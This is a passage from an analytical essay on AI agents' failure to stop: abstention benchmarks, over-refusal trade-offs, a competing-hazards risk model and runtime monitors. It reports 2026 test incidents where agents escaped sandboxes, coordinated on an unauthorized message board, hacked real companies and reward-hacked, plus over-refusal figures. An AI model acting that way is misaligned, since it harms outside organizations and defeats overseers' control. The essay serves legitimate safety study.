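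The log shows only that the agent received the information. The walker's impossible locations were also in a tool's output, and nothing suggests that any model recognized them as impossible. The 74% therefore includes cases in which the agent overlooked the problem as well as cases in which it recognized the problem but went ahead. GPT-5.4, for example, noted that a file was confidential and embargoed, decided to write a brief internal analysis anyway, and disclosed the contents.

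In another task, agents were not allowed to cancel a trip unless traveller verification succeeded, and the verification tool returned only errors. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel, while the later GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't call the tool at all. It was capable enough to check the traveller's identity another way, through the user's account record, and then cancelled, whereas a simpler program might have stopped.

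Claude Opus 4.7 was the most restrained model overall. It was the only one to do better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%), and its paired accuracy of 59.4% was about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

GPT-5.5 was also less consistent on tasks it should have declined. When it attempted every task three times, its result varied on 16.2% of these tasks, compared with 9.6% of the feasible ones. An agent that declines a dangerous task in a test may therefore accept the same task later.

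### Tasks with a missing tool

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) focused on tasks made impossible by missing tools. Their method, FeasiGen, runs three strong models on ordinary tasks, finds the tools that every successful run used, and removes them. This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks, and human checkers agreed that about 95% of a sample were impossible. The main measure was the rate of false continues, in which an agent carries on with a task it should have stopped.

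The rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest Qwen model in the test. Continuing also used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early. Long tasks with several turns of conversation were the hardest, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 99.1% of them.

Reasoning helped here more than it did in *AbstentionBench*. Turning it on lowered the false-continue rate of two mid-sized Qwen models by 14.6 percentage points each, to 61.1% and 57.8%, but raised the largest Qwen model's rate from 40.0% to 44.7%. With reasoning on, the largest model tended to suggest outside services to the user, while with reasoning off, it just said it lacked the tool.

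Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Cheng and colleagues told every model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, so the models had a specific question to reason about. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tsvilodub and colleagues also warned their models about missing information and still found a larger gap in the reasoning versions. Step-by-step reasoning may also be better suited to detecting a missing tool, since a model can list the tools it needs and compare them with those it has. Finally, Cheng and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the same model, while most of the *AbstentionBench* evidence compares models with different training. Reasoning could help a particular model find a flaw even if the training that taught it to reason made it more likely to answer.

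The false-continue rate has two weaknesses as a measure of good judgement. An agent that stopped on every task would score 0%, so the rate means little without the success rate on feasible tasks. This applies even to the best result, a rate of 2.6% when one model planned the task and another carried it out. Some false continues may also be harmless. Cheng and colleagues report that models often gave correct answers without the missing tool, perhaps because they had memorized them from public tests. But for every model, their count of these correct answers equals the count of false continues, so we can't tell from it how many of the answers were right.

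Planning puzzles give a cleaner test because some can be proved unsolvable. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), systems built on models such as GPT-4o were given unsolvable puzzles and identified them as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). When a system acted step by step and didn't identify the puzzle as unsolvable, about nine in ten attempts ended because it tried an illegal move.

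### Declining too often

The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a system declines something it could have done properly. The planning systems wrongly declared a solvable puzzle hopeless in only 1 of 1,440 attempts. Other systems make this error often. By the measure that Nguyen and colleagues used, the same ten models that leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions leaned towards abstaining on 32% of answerable ones. Those models were poor at telling the two kinds of question apart, rather than generally biased towards answering.

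In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 18.8% of the feasible tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash declined 5.4% of them. Suppose a company gives each agent 1,000 tasks, of which 50 should be declined. At the rates in the benchmark, the results would be roughly:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Properly declined | 40 | 22 |
| Should have been declined but weren't | 10 | 28 |
| Needlessly declined | 179 | 51 |

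The more cautious agent avoids about 18 failures but adds about 128 needless refusals. That is worthwhile if a failure is more than about seven times as bad as a needless refusal. If silently holding back counts as success, the threshold rises to about fourteen times, because Gemini 3 Flash does this more often. The extra caution would probably be worthwhile at either threshold for an agent that pays invoices, but not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

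Telling an agent to be careful can make over-refusal worse. A strict instruction to check every request raised the paired accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, which had been too eager. The same instruction raised the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.7 correctly declined from 79.0% to 92.9%. But the model also declined 40.7% of the feasible tasks, and its paired accuracy fell from 59.1% to 51.2%.

A system can decline correctly more often without completing fewer feasible tasks. Luo, Wen and colleagues (*HERA*, October 2026) improved the software around GPT-5.6 Luna, including its prompts, tools and the logic that decides when to continue. On 60 new pairs of tasks, correct abstention rose from 61.7% to 83.3%, and completion of feasible tasks rose from 68.3% to 76.7%.

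### Erosion or lack of improvement

Later models should abstain less reliably than earlier ones if the ability to stop erodes as models improve, and about as reliably if it only fails to improve. *AgentAbstain* seems at first to show erosion in some families. GPT-5 abstained correctly on 69.8% of the tasks it should have declined, and GPT-5.5 on 61.1%. DeepSeek's rate fell from 52.1% for V3.2 to 42.8% for V4 Pro.

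A model may abstain less because it has become worse at recognizing bad tasks, or because it needs stronger evidence before it declines one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of bad tasks the model declines, F is the share of good tasks it declines, and z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A model with a higher d′ is better at telling bad tasks from good ones, and one with a higher c leans more towards acting.

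| Model | Acts correctly | Abstains correctly | Both | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% | 1.39 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4% | 52.1% | 41.4% | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 2.06 | 0.56 |
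| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 65.6% | 49.7% | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 1.73 | 0.01 |

Based on these figures, GPT-5 declines about 74% of bad tasks and 23% of good ones, while GPT-5.5 declines about 66% and 9%. The newer model accepts more bad tasks, but it distinguishes them from good ones better and could decline more of them if its threshold for declining were lower. DeepSeek's ability to distinguish them hardly changed, but its threshold moved towards acting. Neither family lost the ability to recognize a bad task, but users who switch from the old model to the new one will see more false continues.

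In the Gemini and Claude rows, the later model discriminates better. These rows are weaker evidence of progress over time, because Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also smaller and cheaper than the models they are paired with.

*AgentAbstain* also reports that success on one half of a pair has almost no relation to success on the other half. The average correlation is about −0.10, and none of the 17 models shows a significant positive one. This is not strong support for the third premise, because the correlation could be low even if skill at a task did bring skill at declining it. The two tasks in a pair are nearly identical, so an agent that is eager to act will tend to act on both, passing the task it should do and failing the one it should decline. This pushes the correlation down and can hide a real link between competence and judgement. The differences in d′ between models are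 a better guide, and they show that the ability to tell the tasks apart varies and can grow.

The newest results show the same pattern. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, among the most recent models tested, got both halves right in 42 of their 60 pairs, while the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna managed 29 with the same basic software. The sample is small and the tasks differ from those in *AgentAbstain*, so 70% here doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra has overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luna also reached 42 pairs with the improved software, so the improvement helped it as much as switching to the stronger model.

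The best evidence of erosion is still the drop in recall after reasoning training, because Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with the same starting point. But the evidence covers only one kind of training in models that are now old, and Tsvilodub and colleagues reversed much of the effect in small models by changing the reward. Model size had no consistent effect across studies. It made almost no difference in *AbstentionBench*. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the largest Qwen model stopped more often than the smallest, while Llama 3.1's false-continue rate rose by 29.3% from the 70-billion-parameter version to the 405-billion-parameter one. Cheng's team attributes the difference to how each developer trains its models.

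The third premise is therefore false as stated, because some broader and more capable models are also better at recognizing when to stop. There is good support for a weaker version, that the ability to stop lags behind the ability to act and doesn't automatically improve with it. Because of that lag, the number of failures can rise even while the failure rate falls. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and should decline 50 of them. If it fails to decline 40% of those 50, it fails 20 times. If a better agent fails to decline only 30%, but its owner trusts it with 5,000 tasks of the same mix, it should decline 250 and fails 75 times.

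## When carrying on does more harm than stopping

The argument's last premise is that carrying on in unfamiliar conditions does more harm than stopping. Whether that is true depends on how serious the mistakes are as well as how many there are. An agent that wrongly goes ahead with 75 tasks a month can still be worth having if each mistake is easy to fix.

### Three responses to an unfamiliar situation

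A machine that can't respond correctly to an unfamiliar situation may halt, act incompetently or competently pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent could stand still, run into an enemy or, as Langosco and colleagues' agent did, run skilfully past the coin to the end of the level.

The agents ran past the coin because in training it had always lain beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. An agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. An agent that headed for the wall therefore earned the same reward as one that headed for the coin, and more training of the same kind could not have changed that. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the standard agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and still learned the wrong goal.

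More varied training works better. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that when the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level. The 2023 paper describes a test of a method called ACE, in which an agent trained with the coin at the end and then kept learning on levels where the coin had moved. The agent went for the coin even though it received no information about rewards on the new levels. Both remedies depend on levels in which the coin and the wall are apart, and a developer who hasn't thought that they might be apart has no reason to include such levels in training.

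The CoinRun agents' mistake lost them only a coin, but an agent with a bank account or an internet connection could do far more harm by acting just as competently on a mistake.

### Harm per error

Some invented figures show how much depends on the harm each error does. Suppose a narrow machine halts in 95% of unfamiliar cases, doing 1 unit of harm each time, and makes an error in the other 5%, doing 100 units each time. A general machine never halts, and it handles 97% of the same cases correctly, doing no harm, but makes an error in the other 3%.

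| Machine | Cost of each error | Average cost per unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 |
| General | 100 | 0.03 × 100 = 3 |
| General | 1,000 | 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 |

The general machine is better if its errors are as harmful as the narrow one's, and much worse if they are ten times as harmful. The two break even when each of the general machine's errors does about 198 units of harm, roughly twice as much as each of the narrow machine's.

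If an error does 1,000 units of harm for both machines, the narrow machine's average is 50.95, and the general one is better again. High stakes alone therefore don't make the premise true. For it to be true, the general machine's errors have to be more harmful than the narrow one's, perhaps because its owner gives it more access or because it can work around obstacles that would have stopped a simpler program.

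The 95% figure is also a high estimate of how often the narrow machine halts in unfamiliar cases. Conventional programs often halt on malformed inputs, but they commonly continue when a false value looks acceptable. If the narrow machine halted in only half of unfamiliar cases, its average cost would be 50.5, compared with 30 for the general machine. It would have to halt in at least 71% of them to do better than the general machine.

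Finally, a halt may do much more than 1 unit of harm. If the narrow machine's other figures stay the same, the two machines are equal when a halt does about 26 units of harm. Relative to a wrong payment, a late invoice does less harm than that, but a halt can do far more when a car is in moving traffic or an aircraft is about to land in fog.

### Repeated attempts

These averages treat each case as a single decision. An agent that can't finish a task may try hundreds of times, and every attempt is another chance to do something its operator hasn't allowed. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models this process using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen.

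At each attempt, the agent may complete the task, stop safely or cause an effect outside its permitted scope. Any of these ends the process in the model. Otherwise the agent tries again, until it runs out of attempts. The three chances per attempt are s for completion, g for a safe stop and e for an out-of-scope effect, and h is their sum. If they stay constant, the chance that the first out-of-scope effect comes at attempt t is e(1 − h)^(t−1), because the process must first survive t − 1 attempts. Adding these up over K attempts gives:

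F(K) = (e/h) · [1 − (1 − h)^K]

As K grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the total approaches e/h. If the task is impossible, s is zero and the limit is e/(e + g). On such a task, an agent that never stops (g = 0) will therefore almost certainly cause an out-of-scope effect given enough attempts, however small e is.

The table shows the result for an impossible task with e = 0.01:

| Attempts | Never stops (g = 0) | Stops at 1% of attempts (g = 0.01) | Stops at 9% of attempts (g = 0.09) |
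|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | More than 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

An agent's willingness to stop makes little difference over ten attempts but a very large difference over a thousand. A tester who lets each agent try only a few times could therefore miss most of the danger of an agent that never gives up.

Finishing a task ends the risk of harm, just as stopping does. Suppose an agent never stops, and each attempt at a feasible task has a 10% chance of finishing it and a 1% chance of causing harm. The long-run risk of harm is then 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. Impossible tasks are particularly dangerous for a persistent agent because it can never finish them. Greater skill can reduce the risk, because a more capable agent finishes more tasks before it causes harm.

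Skill can also increase the risk. Bouke writes e as a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its scope and b is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, or about half of the runs with an attempt. A more capable agent may get through barriers that would stop a weaker one, which raises b even if a stays the same.

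The best experimental evidence that it helps to give an agent a way out comes from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Bouke reports that GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a person to review. This fits a rise in g, though the new option may also have made the agent less inclined to try cheating.

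### The agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a government institute disclosed that agents had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Such tests typically ask an agent to break into a practice system, and the testers had removed some of the safeguards that public versions of the models have. At worst, stopping would have meant a failed test, so carrying on clearly did more harm.

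The largest incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and those that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident.

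The test, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculated that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task as one of the other 700 ((93%/198) / (7%/700)).

The ratio doesn't prove that impossibility caused the behaviour, because agents also work longer on hard tasks and so have more chances to stray. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that participation in the message board could rise with both task difficulty and how much an agent reasoned. Bouke reads its chart as showing that participation rose from about zero at the three lowest reasoning-effort settings to about 7% at the highest. The competing-hazards model predicts roughly this pattern for agents that seldom give up.

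The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, had a smaller incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The investigation found no resulting harm outside the test, partly because a human reviewer refused the most serious attempt.

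In some of these runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because agents also strayed in some runs where they had everything they needed.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it searched its past tests and found six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in test records that its first search had missed. Moon (2026) reports in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* that a similar misconfiguration by a testing partner let Google's Gemini reach three real companies.

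Earlier incidents were fewer and mostly smaller. Bouke examined 22 incident reports covering January 2025 to September 2026. Two of the cases from 2025 were experiments whose effects stayed inside the test environment. In a third, in July 2025, an agent went ahead with a prohibited action and deleted a company's production database. That case is the only one of the 22 that happened in ordinary use.

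### Competence towards the wrong end

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents resemble CoinRun in that the agents stayed highly capable in conditions their developers had not planned for. One of Anthropic's research models lost contact with its practice target, looked for other targets, and broke into the systems of organizations that had nothing to do with the test. A simple program written to attack only the original address would have failed to connect and stopped.

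Some of OpenAI's agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had found it, and they kept working on the attack, in many cases for days. This extra work could not have improved their scores.

Goal misgeneralization explains part of this. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate through an approved tool, and it believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from that training. Like running to the right, cooperation earned rewards in training and continued where nobody wanted it.

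But the agents' cheating has another source. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, which researchers call reward hacking. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward, but these agents learned the behaviour that a faulty reward favoured, so more accurate generalization from their training would not have helped.

### Runs that stopped

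Some agents did stop. OpenAI reports that a few read the message board, described the activity as unethical and declined to take part. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, according to Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering. Google called the episode a case of mistaken identity and said the model had acted appropriately, but each time Gemini stopped only after it had entered a real company's site.

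Anthropic's research model also stopped when it recognized a real company's name. In July, Anthropic was cautiously hopeful about this because the model was the newest of the three involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, tested how reliable the stop was. Researchers restarted the model many times from the point where it had recognized the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these replays.

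If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of doing so within a hundred. But its decisions may be linked, so that once it continues, it keeps continuing. Anthropic doesn't know whether they are. Either way, one recorded stop is weak evidence that a model will stop next time.

Giving the model a clear way to stop had a much larger effect. The researchers replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task with a command, without penalty, if it gave a good reason for believing the environment had failed. When replayed from the point where it lost its original target, the model gave up within four turns every time. When replayed from a later point, where it had already been debating whether its surroundings were real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. In the competing-hazards model, the same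 agent's g can therefore vary greatly depending on whether its operator provides a way to stop and when the agent can use it.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable, recognized that the task was now impossible and issued a command to abort. The command did nothing because the test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for the target, entered an outside organization's system and continued until it had used up its budget.

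In this run, the model detected the problem and tried to stop, but the software around it failed to act on the command. The run is therefore an exception to the idea that learned systems can't stop. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed in a similar way, because it wasn't connected to the program that sent the orders. An incident report that recorded only the outcome would have counted the run as one more agent that carried on. The failed command doesn't excuse the model's later actions, though, since it could have waited until its budget ran out without touching anyone else's system.

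### Uneventful runs

According to 13 of the 22 incident reports (59%) that Bouke examined, the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help. People write incident reports after something has gone wrong, so the reports rarely include runs in which an agent stopped early, finished its task or tried something that a barrier blocked. The 59% therefore doesn't measure how often agents carry on in general.

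The available base rates differ enormously. Anthropic initially found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, the company that built the tests involved in the Anthropic and Google incidents, puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. AISI's figure is ten in 122, or 8%, but it comes from a single challenge with open internet access and sometimes faulty instructions. None of these rates applies directly to an agent that pays invoices.

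A low rate can still produce incidents when companies run many agents. If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 independent runs is 63%. Most of the runs were harmless, but the few harmful ones occurred at several organizations within a few months.

Irregular also reports that incidents usually came late, often after hundreds of turns. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, took about 1,800 actions against its practice target before it found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the competing-hazards model, in which the chance of an out-of-scope effect is the same at every attempt and the first one is at least as likely to come early as late. The chance probably rises as an agent runs out of permitted options. If so, a short test would underestimate the risk by even more than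 the table suggests.

Incident reports also omit much of the information needed to test the model. Nine of the 22 don't make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, and a second reader's classifications on this point matched the first's for only 55% of the reports. Of 102 published evaluations that Bouke reviewed, only 20 recorded safe stops and violations as separate outcomes, and none supplied all the data needed to estimate the probabilities in the model. The formula shows how the risk could build up, but nobody has yet measured e and g together for a current agent.

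### Recognizing more situations correctly

Better generalization should also help a system recognize its situation. A more capable security agent, for example, is more likely to notice that its target is a real company. On this view, the incidents come from a temporary stage in which agents can act in unfamiliar situations but don't yet understand them well enough.

Anthropic's comparison of Claude models partly supports this. Researchers simulated the incidents. One simulation was a hacking exercise that the agent could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Another set of tasks, in ordinary software work, required the agent to test or break the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

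| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Claude Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, never tried to leave the sandbox. But in the hacking exercise it did worse than Opus 4.6, an older model, and Mythos 5 did far worse than any other. The rates don't rise or fall steadily with capability. Anthropic suspects that they reflect differences in training, particularly in how often flawed training tasks had rewarded cheating. The company also warns that an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly,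 that their surroundings were simulated.

Recognition also has to affect what the agent does. When researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. It could recognize a real system, but after committing to a plan it explained away most of the signs.

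The researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to that plan and made it more obvious that the systems were real. The model now said they might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original action entirely, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

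Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It usually identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In unaltered replays it acted against the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The missing information was about permission, and recognizing the target more accurately could not supply it.

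A reminder of the permitted scope also lost its effect quickly. Claude Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time right after reading the reminder, but only 40% of the time three turns later. A person may also forget an instruction they read at the start of a shift, but an agent can take thousands of actions in one run.

In the harm account, if each of the general machine's errors does 1,000 units of harm, its recognition error rate has to fall from 3% to below about 0.6% before it does less harm on average than the narrow machine, which averages 5.95. If each error does 10,000 units, the rate has to fall below 0.06%. A system can therefore make errors less often and still do more harm on average if its owner extends its reach faster than its judgement improves.

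No published study measures both quantities for the same agents over time. The 2026 incidents did real but fairly limited harm. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and the most serious impact Anthropic identified in its July account was access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The agents' reach also depended partly on how people had set up the tests. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's public products.

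Whether carrying on does more harm than stopping depends on the task. Carrying on did more harm in these tests, where a halt was harmless, the agents could try again thousands of times, and an open connection gave them access to other people's systems. For an agent that sorts photographs on a disconnected computer, an error does so little harm that frequent halts would probably be worse.

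## Building a stop around a learned system

A machine can still stop itself even if the learned system inside it rarely does. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system in operation and triggers a stop or a simpler fallback. They call this runtime assurance. A company that checks its learned invoice reader's output against the old list of currency codes is using it on a small scale. The company can hold back a payment instantly, but a moving car needs many metres to stop, so the car's monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong.

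### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It lets engineers use a controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe. The design has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the normal work. It can be a neural network.
- The fallback controller does much less, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify.
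- The monitor regularly checks a safety condition and gives control to the fallback before the condition fails.

In a driverless delivery car, the advanced controller might be a network that steers, accelerates and brakes, while the fallback only brakes hard in a straight line. Several times a second, the monitor goes through the same steps:

1. It reads the car's speed and the clear distance ahead.
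2. It calculates the distance the car would need to stop if the network kept control until the next check and accelerated as hard as it could.
3. If the clear distance is longer than that, the network keeps control.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over and brakes.

The monitor checks only whether the fallback could still prevent a collision, not whether the network is driving sensibly. Engineers can therefore verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them without understanding the network.

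### When the monitor must switch

For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the distance needed is

vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2b) + m

Here v is the car's speed, A is its maximum acceleration, b is the braking rate, and m is a safety margin. T is the longest time the network could stay in control, which is the interval between checks plus the delay before the brakes take effect.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to take effect, so T is 0.4 seconds. In that time the car could travel 15 × 0.4 + ½ × 3 × 0.4² = 6.2 metres and reach 16.2 metres per second. Braking from that speed at 6 metres per second squared takes 16.2² / 12 = 21.9 metres. With a margin of 2 metres, the monitor must switch when the clear distance falls to 30.1 metres.

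A monitor that allowed only for braking from the current speed would wait until 20.8 metres, which could be more than 9 metres too late.

The distance rises steeply with speed, and it rises further on a wet road, where the brakes in this example are half as effective:

| Speed | Distance needed, dry road | Distance needed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 7.4 m | 10.6 m |
| 36 km/h | 16.7 m | 27.1 m |
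| 54 km/h | 30.1 m | 52.0 m |
| 72 km/h | 47.7 m | 85.1 m |
| 108 km/h | 95.4 m | 176.5 m |

### The case for a simple guard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for this kind of design in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, where they call the monitor a guard. They begin with the limits of testing. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours. A critical system on an airliner must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by tests alone would take about that long, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

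Aircraft makers avoid this problem by also examining how a system works. If engineers are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more without one. That makes the necessary testing feasible, especially if the makers initially need to cover only the first year and can then build on experience in service.

Engineers can't gain that initial confidence in a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights that nobody chose individually. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the network as little as possible and relying as much as possible on a guard that engineers can examine. The braking guard consists of one formula and four constants.

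A guard that intervenes often may be unacceptable even if it is reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power stations as a model. An ordinary control system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes if the plant nears the edge of its safe range. If both fail, an assured shutdown system guarantees the stop. Emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, so the limitation system is useful even though the guarantee does not depend on it.

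They suggest similar layers for a driverless car. Its main system might recognize a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while a simple emergency guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. A safety layer between them could change lanes early, so that the emergency guard never has to act.

### When the monitor's assumptions fail

The guarantee holds only while the monitor's assumptions are true. Suppose the monitor assumes a dry road but the road is wet. At 54 km/h, it switches to the fallback 30.1 metres from the obstacle, but the car may need 52.0 metres to stop. In the worst case, the car hits the obstacle at about 39 km/h, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

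Engineers could make the monitor assume a wet road at all times. At 54 km/h, the car would then brake whenever it had less than 52 metres of clear road ahead, even in dry weather, which would make it almost useless in a city. They could instead add a sensor for wet roads, but the guarantee would depend on that sensor.

The clear distance is an even harder input to guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". If the car's perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on it will calculate that the road is clear. They apply this criticism to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules with a braking formula much like the one above, when it uses the same model of the road as the main system.

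Some machines can have a guard that is fully independent of their learned components. If an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, its guard needs only the aircraft's position, which a conventional navigation system can provide. But a car shares the road with people and other vehicles, and current guards can't recognize all of these without learned perception.

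A crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how perception can fail even when the sensors detect something. An Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road, although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unspecified object and a bicycle, and according to Bloomfield and Rushby, it never established where she was heading. US accident investigators found that Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had built in a one-second delay before emergency action to reduce false alarms.

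A second perception system of a different design could catch some of these errors. If each system fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that nobody can feasibly show that the failures are independent. Both systems may fail on scenes that are hard for any system to interpret.

They also suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a motorway needs cameras that look further ahead and a guard that reduces speed early. Another component would detect the current conditions and select the guard, and engineers would have to assure that component too. Even with the monitor, the system must still recognize unfamiliar conditions, but the task is reduced to a few specific questions, such as whether the road is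 wet. Engineers have a better chance of answering those reliably than of detecting everything a network might find unfamiliar.

### Where a car may drive and how it gives up

The car industry limits these questions in advance by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. These can include road types, areas, weather, speeds and times of day. The domain is similar to the hand-written invoice program's list of currencies, except that a car may have to use its sensors to detect whether it is still inside its domain.

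A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that a car reaches when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Under J3016, the industry's standard for levels of driving automation, a level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over.

Restricting where a system operates is a quick way to add a missing stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. The same day, before it had a final remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, covers 3,791 vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*,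 2026).

The cars detected the flooding, but on faster roads they did not always stop. Keeping them away from floods made this weakness matter less, as long as Waymo could predict where floods would occur, but did not fix it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but in some cases a car asked a remote worker to confirm its decision before moving. So many cars did this at once that a backlog of requests built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

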